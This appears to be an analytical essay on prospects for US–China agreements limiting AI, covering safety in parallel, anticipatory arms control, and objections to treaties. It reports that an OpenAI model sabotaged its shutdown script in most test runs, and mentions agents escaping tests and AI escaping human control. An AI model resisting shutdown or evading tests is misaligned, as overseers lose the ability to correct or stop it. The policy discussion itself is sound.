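The Cuban missile crisis severely frightened the superpowers in 1962 without leading to nuclear war, but the rules on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents came only after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Anyone who wants an agreement on AI has to hope for a warning like the missile crisis, because there might be no second chance if an AI system escaped human control.

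The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 were a warning of this kind: they did limited damage and changed some minds. According to Axios, Sam Altman, long a leading advocate of fast development, said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later suggested pacing AI to give society time to adapt. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

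In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) describes a week at the United Nations in September when 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards. But President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Earlier that month, Bessent had said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

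The incident channel followed the warning within days, so the warning may have helped produce a useful interim measure, but it did not create an opening for binding limits. The next incident might create one, but nobody can choose how severe that incident will be.

### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal depends least on binding agreements becoming possible. "AI safety in parallel" means that the United States and China each make their own AI safer because their own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible now and treats any that emerge as a bonus.

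The two governments would still talk, to exchange methods of finding and reducing dangers and to learn what precautions the other takes. Without that information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race, and may do the same. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to believe whatever their Chinese counterparts tell them, but in a long technical discussion it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. Knowing this helps officials judge the other side's competence and, to some extent, predict what it will do.

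The proposal's main strength is that it produces benefits even if the deadlock never ends. It would also keep safety separate from bargaining. If Chinese officials offered more safety work in return for access to chips, Sheehan would want the Americans to refuse, because a government that made AI safer only as a concession would do it badly.

That is probably right for research, which requires enthusiasm, but less so for a limit that others can check. The 1962 Cuban missile crisis ended with a trade, and neither side had to like the other's terms. Sheehan also concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. They could do that only if someone had already prepared the alternatives.

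### Anticipatory arms control

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues for acting before AI becomes embedded in nuclear and biological weapons programmes. It defines anticipatory arms control as restraint that begins before armed forces have adapted a technology to their purposes or the technology has become hard to limit. There is much less room for restraint once a company has released a capability or nuclear planners have come to rely on it.

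A treaty forum would take a long time to address the problem. In 2026, negotiators at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference removed every reference to AI from the draft final document, and the conference then failed to agree on one. AI also fits poorly with treaties that count objects, because many of its effects will appear in the systems it changes, such as software that interprets missile warnings. Company engineers choose how a model works, governments know how they might use it, and weapons specialists know what could go wrong. Shaw and colleagues argue that these groups need a permanent place to meet.

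Their own attempt began in April 2026 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. More than 100 people attended from companies, governments, universities and American weapons laboratories. The organisers later published seven principles and plan a second meeting in April 2027. One principle, human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, is specific enough to affect how a command system is built. Others, such as "AI must protect human survival", would exclude almost nothing in practice.

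Acting early has good precedents, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. But neither superpower badly wanted to, whereas armed forces already want and use AI. A language model's misleading report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, so it is too late to act beforehand in intelligence work. Acting early is more likely to work where governments still hesitate to use AI, as with nuclear launch decisions. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many companies and investors don't yet see this kind of restraint as their responsibility, so the next meeting will need to include people who are harder to convince.

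### The false-assurance objection

Advocates of binding limits think softer measures address a smaller problem than the one that exists. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) that testing models before release and controlling their export "fall far short". Miotti's reason is that companies are trying to build systems that would be far more capable than people and could overpower any government. Miotti concludes that, since nobody knows how to control such a system, the only solution is an international ban on developing one.

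Miotti thinks monitoring is feasible for now because a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and satellites can see large data centres. But better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. In September, after the summer's break-ins, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

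Inadequate measures can do harm if people think they are enough. A minister who can point to a hotline, a testing institute and company promises may see no reason to take political risks for a treaty. Voluntary safety thresholds also imply that there is an acceptable way to keep building more capable models, which makes anyone who asks for a halt look extreme. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the related complaint that an American accord with AI companies lets them define their own oversight.

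The most recent demands go well beyond a pledge. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomes calls for pacing and coordination but wants every country to license AI developers before they build a system and again before they release it. Executives would face criminal liability for serious harm, and governments would halt work on AI that improves itself. Each country could begin with its own laws, without waiting for a treaty.

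The objection is strong against declarations and self-regulation, but it doesn't apply equally to all interim work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, recommends starting with transparency, confidence-building and the development of verification methods, then adding commitments gradually. A verifiable ban requires much of the same preparation as a modest limit. Advocates of either could reduce the risk of false assurance by publishing, with each measure, a list of the dangers it doesn't address.

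### The exploitation objection

Dodge and Hochberg think an agreement would be worse than no agreement. American courts and officials would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from a rule that slowed everyone else. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements as precedents.

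They also fear that cooperation spreads technology. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953 offered other countries nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud computing and expertise while it develops its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control of key parts of the supply chain will last five to ten years.

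This objection is serious for a treaty that nobody can verify. The Soviet Union's record supports it, since the country continued its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The objection is weaker against a hotline or an incident-reporting form, which would give China little to exploit. It also assumes that China wants to use a treaty as a trap, but Beijing has so far proposed no limits or inspections.

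Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has two problems. First, they argue that inspectors cannot usefully monitor computing power, but their own policy requires officials to track chips and find out who is renting them. A register of chips would help to enforce export controls now and a treaty later. Second, they report experiments in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. If models may resist control, keeping chips from China does nothing to prevent an accident in California, and faster development may make one more likely.

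### How soon, and for whose benefit?

These positions differ partly because their supporters expect the danger at different times. If superintelligence is three years away, five-year projects will finish too late, and Miotti is right to ask for limits based on the chip counts and satellites that already exist. If it is fifteen years away, there is time to build better instruments, and Sheehan's patience looks sensible.

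The most commonly cited evidence is how much work AI does inside AI companies. In June, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). That doesn't show how much faster research has become, since people may still have to decide what to build and check whether it works. A company could learn more by measuring, during a waiting period, how long the same advance takes with and without the newest model. Evaluators could also track how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls, and whether agents still escape from tests after this summer's new safeguards.

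The second disagreement is about self-interest. Suppose a precaution would cost a country $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of expected harm worldwide, including $8 billion in that country and $8 billion in its main rival, which faces the same choice. Neither country would take the precaution alone. If both did, each would pay $10 billion and avoid $16 billion of harm. An agreement could capture this gain, which safety in parallel would miss.

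If the danger is human extinction, each country's own losses would be enough to justify almost any precaution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares therefore expect any state that understood the threat to want a ban, according to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Center for American Progress argues more narrowly that China's leaders might fear that an uncontrollable American model would cause chaos and threaten their rule.

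Both governments have unilaterally imposed some burdens on their own AI companies. China makes companies register and test their models, and in 2026 the United States kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. But these measures mainly restrict what companies release, not the training of stronger models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes pressure on every country not to slow down alone, and Bessent's remark about a pause suggests that this pressure is real when it comes to training. If a government slowed its own companies' training while its rival carried on, that would be good evidence for Sheehan's view. The case for a binding agreement would be stronger if both governments privately judged a precaution worthwhile and still waited for each other.

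Finally, they disagree about whether contact helps a rival. Dodge and Hochberg point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four. They also believe that a leading Chinese company trained its model on the outputs of Western models. Both are good reasons for caution, but the alleged help came through commercial products, so ending talks between officials would not have prevented it.

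Better evidence would come from the exchanges themselves. Before a technical meeting, each side could privately record what it planned to disclose and what it thought the other already knew. Over the following months, American evaluators could check whether openly available Chinese models improved faster on the subject of the meeting than on comparable subjects. They would have to allow for independent discoveries, and a single meeting would prove little. After several meetings, officials could drop the topics that seemed to help a rival's capabilities and continue with the rest.
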